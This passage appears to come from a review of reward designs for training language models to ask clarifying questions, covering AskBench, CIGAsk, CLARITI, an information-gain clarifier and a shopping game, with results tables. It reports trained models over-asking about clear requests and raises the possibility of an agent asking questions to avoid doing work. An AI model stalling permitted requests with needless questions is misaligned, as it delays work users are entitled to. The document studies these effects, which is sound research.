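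AskBench, the benchmark in *When and What to Ask*, comes with a reward that also counts the final answer. Its tasks start from exam questions. Some have details removed, so that a 65-year-old man with diabetes and acute chest pain becomes "a patient" with chest pain. Others contain a false claim that the model has to correct. A larger model acts as judge and scores each message:

- a question that targets every missing detail: +1
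- a question that targets some of them: +0.8
- a question that targets none: −0.8
- an answer before the last turn: −2
- on the last turn, a correct answer: +1, a wrong answer: −1, and another question: −2.

The formula deducts points for vague questions and for asking repeatedly without ever answering. But its highest reward for a question goes to a message that asks everything at once, and the score doesn't depend on whether the model has already asked about the same detail. The formula also makes no exception for a model that answers early because it already knows enough.

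After training on tasks with missing details, the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered 61.5% of such tasks correctly, up from 33.2%. It obtained every missing detail before giving 67.9% of its answers, up from 21.4%. This second increase is better evidence about asking, because the training also made the model better at answering. Its accuracy on the original medical exam questions, with nothing removed, rose from 65.3% to 93.6%.

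### Rewards for replies that help

A question can target a real gap and still get a reply that doesn't help. CIGAsk, the method that *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* introduced in September 2026, therefore measures the effect of the reply. A frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply deleted. The question earns:

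0.3 × (ln P(correct answer, with reply) − ln P(correct answer, without reply))

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the reward for the question is 0.3 × ln 4, or about 0.42. If the reply changes nothing, the reward is zero, so a vague question is rarely worth asking. In one example, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covers two years. A model without this training asked for more context, received only a rephrasing of the request, and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then answered correctly.

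A model that never asks can't learn from this part of the reward, because there are no questions to score. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus or penalty that depends on whether annotators labelled the request ambiguous. Asking about an ambiguous request earns 0.3 points, and not asking loses 0.3. Asking about a clear request also loses 0.3, while answering it directly brings neither a bonus nor a penalty. The final answer is worth up to 1 point, which a model misses if it asks and then stops.

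The table shows what each part contributed for a 7B model on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. The answer score measures overlap with the correct answer, and a perfect match scores 1.

| Reward used in training | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer, reply and label | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Final answer and reply | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
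| Final answer and label | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The model rarely asked questions when it was rewarded only for its final answer, even though asking would have improved its answers. It had never asked questions before this stage of training, so it probably produced too few good ones to learn from.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that use tools. A small separate model, the clarifier, monitors the results of the agent's tool calls and can send the user a question. Its reward is the change in belief about the user's true goal. To measure this, the clarifier computes the average log-probability of the tokens in a written statement of that goal after the exchange and subtracts the average from before it. Staying silent earns 0, and a question can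 earn less than 0 if the reply only distracts, so silence is the better choice when no information is missing.

A simulated user who reveals the whole goal in response to any question would reward vague questions. For training, the team therefore wrote a strict simulated user that gives a detail only when the question is specific and relevant.

The clarifier was trained on retail tasks from τ-bench and tested with five agents on 115 other retail tasks and the 50 airline tasks. On average, success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. An untrained clarifier almost five times as large asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. But one agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, did about as well with the untrained clarifier as with the trained one (39.6% against 39.7%). For that agent, training only reduced the number of questions, from 2.7 to 0.7.

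Success rose by 5.4 points on the airline tasks, which is fewer than three tasks out of 50, and auditors have found faults in about half of the 50. Asking questions could also have improved success only slightly. Qwen3-8B, one of the weaker agents, averaged only 18% success even when it had the user's full goal from the start, compared with 15.4% when the request was vague. The trained clarifier raised its success to 17.8%.

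The two methods use different models to measure the effect of a reply. CIGAsk uses a frozen copy because the reward would drift if the model scored its own questions as it learned. Deng and colleagues use the model being trained because they want the reward to reflect that model's uncertainty, and they report that their reward rose steadily. When CIGAsk used the model being trained instead, its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607. This result favours the frozen copy, but it comes from a single run of each version.

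### Rewards for questions that matter and that users can answer

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first measured which missing details most reduce a coding agent's success. They removed different kinds of information from issues in SWE-bench Verified, ran an agent on 700 of the shortened versions, and estimated how much each kind contributed to success. Information about the error, such as the message a program printed when it crashed, contributed most, followed by advice on how to write the fix. This ranking is rough because the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

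They then trained an 8B model, CLARITI, to write questions for a separate coding agent before it starts work. The reward is the average of four scores:

1. the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer
2. the share that are specific to this issue and don't repeat one another
3. the share that the user could answer, judged by whether the answer appears in the full issue
4. the average importance of the information requested, based on the earlier measurements.

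The scores are applied in order, and a set of questions that does badly on one gets nothing for that score or the ones after it. This prevents a model from doing well on the third score by asking about things the user had already explained. Each score is a share or an average, so adding questions raises the reward only if they are better than the others. The reward therefore doesn't encourage CLARITI to pad its list, even though it doesn't penalize asking more questions.

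On 250 shortened issues, the coding agent solved 22.4% without any questions and 41.6% with the full issue. It solved 36.8% with questions from CLARITI and 35.6% with questions from GPT-5, a difference of three issues, so the two did about equally well. But CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions, with 3.0 per issue compared to 5.1 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was only prompted for this task, and newer models have since appeared.

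Only about 37% of the questions from either CLARITI or GPT-5 were answerable, so a user would still face mostly unanswerable ones. CLARITI seems to have gained mainly from what it asked about. Errors were the subject of 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's.

When the team removed the third score, on answerability, the coding agent's success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than without any questions. They believe unanswerable questions cluttered the agent's instructions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model GPT-5 nano asked questions that were no more answerable, yet the agent solved 29.6% of the issues with them.

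### More questions about clear requests

The table compares the five rewards with one from a shopping game, which charges for every question.

| Reward | Hidden information it needs | Cost of a question | Clear tasks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | Correct answer and an ambiguity label | 0.3 for asking about a clear request | Yes, 84% of PACIFIC |
| CLARITI | Full issue and the importance of each kind of detail | None, but a poor question lowers the average | No |
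| AskBench | Correct answer and a list of missing details or false claims | 0.8 if it targets nothing on the list | No |
| Information gain | User's true goal | None, but a distracting reply can score below 0 | No labelled set |
| HiL-Bench | List of blockers | 0.1 if irrelevant or repeated | No |
| Shopping game | Item the user means | 0.1 for every question | Yes, about two-thirds |

A model that trains only on incomplete tasks has little chance to learn when not to ask. AskBench's results suggest that this matters. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B directly answered every clear task in a separate test set. It directly answered 62.5% of them after training on missing details and 50% after training on false claims. Three and four extra questions would produce those percentages in a set of only eight clear tasks, so the results are weak evidence on their own.

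Larger sets show the same tendency. On tasks with missing details, the share of conversations in which the model asked a question after it had all the information it needed rose from 0.3% to 3.0%. On tasks with false claims, it rose from 0.8% to 46.3% for the version trained on such claims. *When and What to Ask* describes the change as a cautious bias that developers can adjust. The reward is a likely cause, since it subtracts two points for any answer before the last turn.

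CIGAsk trained its model mostly on clear requests and penalised questions about them, yet the model asked a question in response to 26.0% of the clear requests in PACIFIC. Clear requests are so common in PACIFIC that they would account for about three in five of the conversations in which the model asked something. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* says that the model doesn't over-ask, but it bases this on how seldom the model asked about general-knowledge questions.

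The two parts of the reward may conflict. A very helpful reply can earn the model 0.6, more than the 0.3 it loses for asking about a clear request. Without the reward for helpful replies, the model asked about only 16.7% of clear requests.

Users might accept some extra questions in return for better answers. Adding the label bonus raised the share of all PACIFIC requests that the model asked about from roughly 6% to 36%. It also raised the answer score by 0.059, or about 0.2 for each extra conversation with a question. The trade would be worthwhile if the penalty for a question were 0.1 of a correct answer, but not if it were 0.3.

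This reward doesn't always lead to over-asking, however. When trained with the same method, another model, Gemma-2-9B, asked for clarification on 81.3% of the ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of the clear ones. Developers would need to measure both rates for each model they train.

### When reinforcement learning added nothing

The shopping game comes from *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026). A user refers to an item in a shop, such as "that jacket", and the model has to identify it from a list of candidates. The model can name an item or ask up to three questions about features such as the brand, the price or the position in the room. The reward is close to the simple rule in which questions earn nothing. A correct choice adds 1, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1.

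Without training, Qwen2.5-7B asked a question in 51.9% of the clear cases but only 26.1% of the ambiguous ones. Its average reward was 0.486, lower than the 0.584 it would have earned by never asking. Many of its questions were offers to add an item to the cart.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy first trained the model to imitate a program that knew the right item and always picked the question that best narrowed the list. This raised the average reward to 0.938. They then continued training with two standard reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and ArCHer, but neither improved on imitation.

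In one of the five GRPO runs, the model mostly stopped asking second questions, and by the end it answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed more. Its average reward fell only to 0.881, because just 9% of cases needed more than one question. A reward that scores every case correctly can still do little to prevent a bad habit that affects only rare cases.

A third method left the model that writes the questions unchanged and trained only a small add-on that chooses between asking and answering. It did slightly better than imitation, at 0.940, and gave almost the same result in all five runs. More than 99% of the add-on's decisions fit the rule of asking whenever more than one candidate remained.

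This game makes it unusually easy to know when not to ask. Unlike ordinary requests, it comes with a list of possible meanings, and in a clear case the list has only one item. The imitating model asked in every ambiguous case and in no clear one, but it could tell them apart by the length of the list.

The result also doesn't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. Imitation worked well here because the program it copied was close to perfect. CLARITI's success rate was only 24.2% with imitation alone, and reinforcement learning raised it to 36.8%. In AskBench, imitation reached 42.5% accuracy on tasks with missing details, compared with 61.5% for reinforcement learning.

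### Simulated users and disputed labels

All six papers use simulated users in testing, and none reports a trial with real users. Five also use them in training, while CLARITI learned from the scores of a judge model that never replied to its questions. A simulated user matters more in training than in an ordinary benchmark, because a model can adapt to quirks in the program that answers it. In AskBench, the same model plays the user, scores the questions during training, and grades the final test.

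The scores for questions are also less reliable than the scores for answers. *When and What to Ask* compared three judges on 50 conversations. The judges agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 96% to 98% of cases, but on the scores for earlier turns in only 60% to 80%. The part of the reward that teaches a model what to ask therefore depends most on the choice of judge. A different judge still favoured the trained model, so its improvement isn't limited to one judge's scores. CLARITI's training and testing were kept further apart, with different software projects and a different judge for each.

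An experiment with CIGAsk suggests that unreliable users may make an agent ask fewer questions. CIGAsk normally uses GPT-4o to simulate the user and gives it the intended meaning of each request. When a much smaller model replaced GPT-4o, its reply matched the intended meaning in only one of the eight conversations that the researchers checked. For example, when asked which period it meant, it named the 2019 fiscal year instead of the change from the first quarter to the second. With this simulated user, the agent asked for clarification on 46.2% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87.3% with GPT-4o. Real people who reply vaguely or wrongly could have the same effect, even when the agent's questions are good.

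CIGAsk's bonus also depends on labels that people may dispute. For question 985, the French Grand Prix example, one annotator might label the question clear, thinking that anyone who asks for a driver obviously wants a name. Training would then penalise a model for asking about the output format. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* warns that such labels could make a model work less well for groups of users who phrase things differently. A list of missing details avoids the label, but someone still has to decide what counts as missing.

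The intended meaning can also be partly invented. In 23% of the ambiguous training cases that Khebour and Krishnaswamy took from real dialogues, the conversation never narrowed down the candidates, so they picked one at random. In another 29%, it narrowed them to two, and they took the first. This is harmless in a game with a scripted user, but it could teach a model to press real people for preferences they don't have.

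The models in these experiments are small, from 1.7B to 32B parameters. Larger models may need less of this training, or none. Firmer instructions alone greatly increased how much Codex asked on HiL-Bench, and REVOIR chooses its questions without any training. But a small clarifier like CLARITI, working alongside a large agent, could be useful even if the agent never learns to ask.

Composer did learn from real users, and the problem showed up as a drop in editing, not as complaints about its questions. A company that trains an agent this way could track how often the agent finishes the work after it gets a reply, which would help detect whether it asks questions to avoid the work. The company could also check whether the agent has learned to ask about everything by tracking how often it asks about requests that users consider clear.
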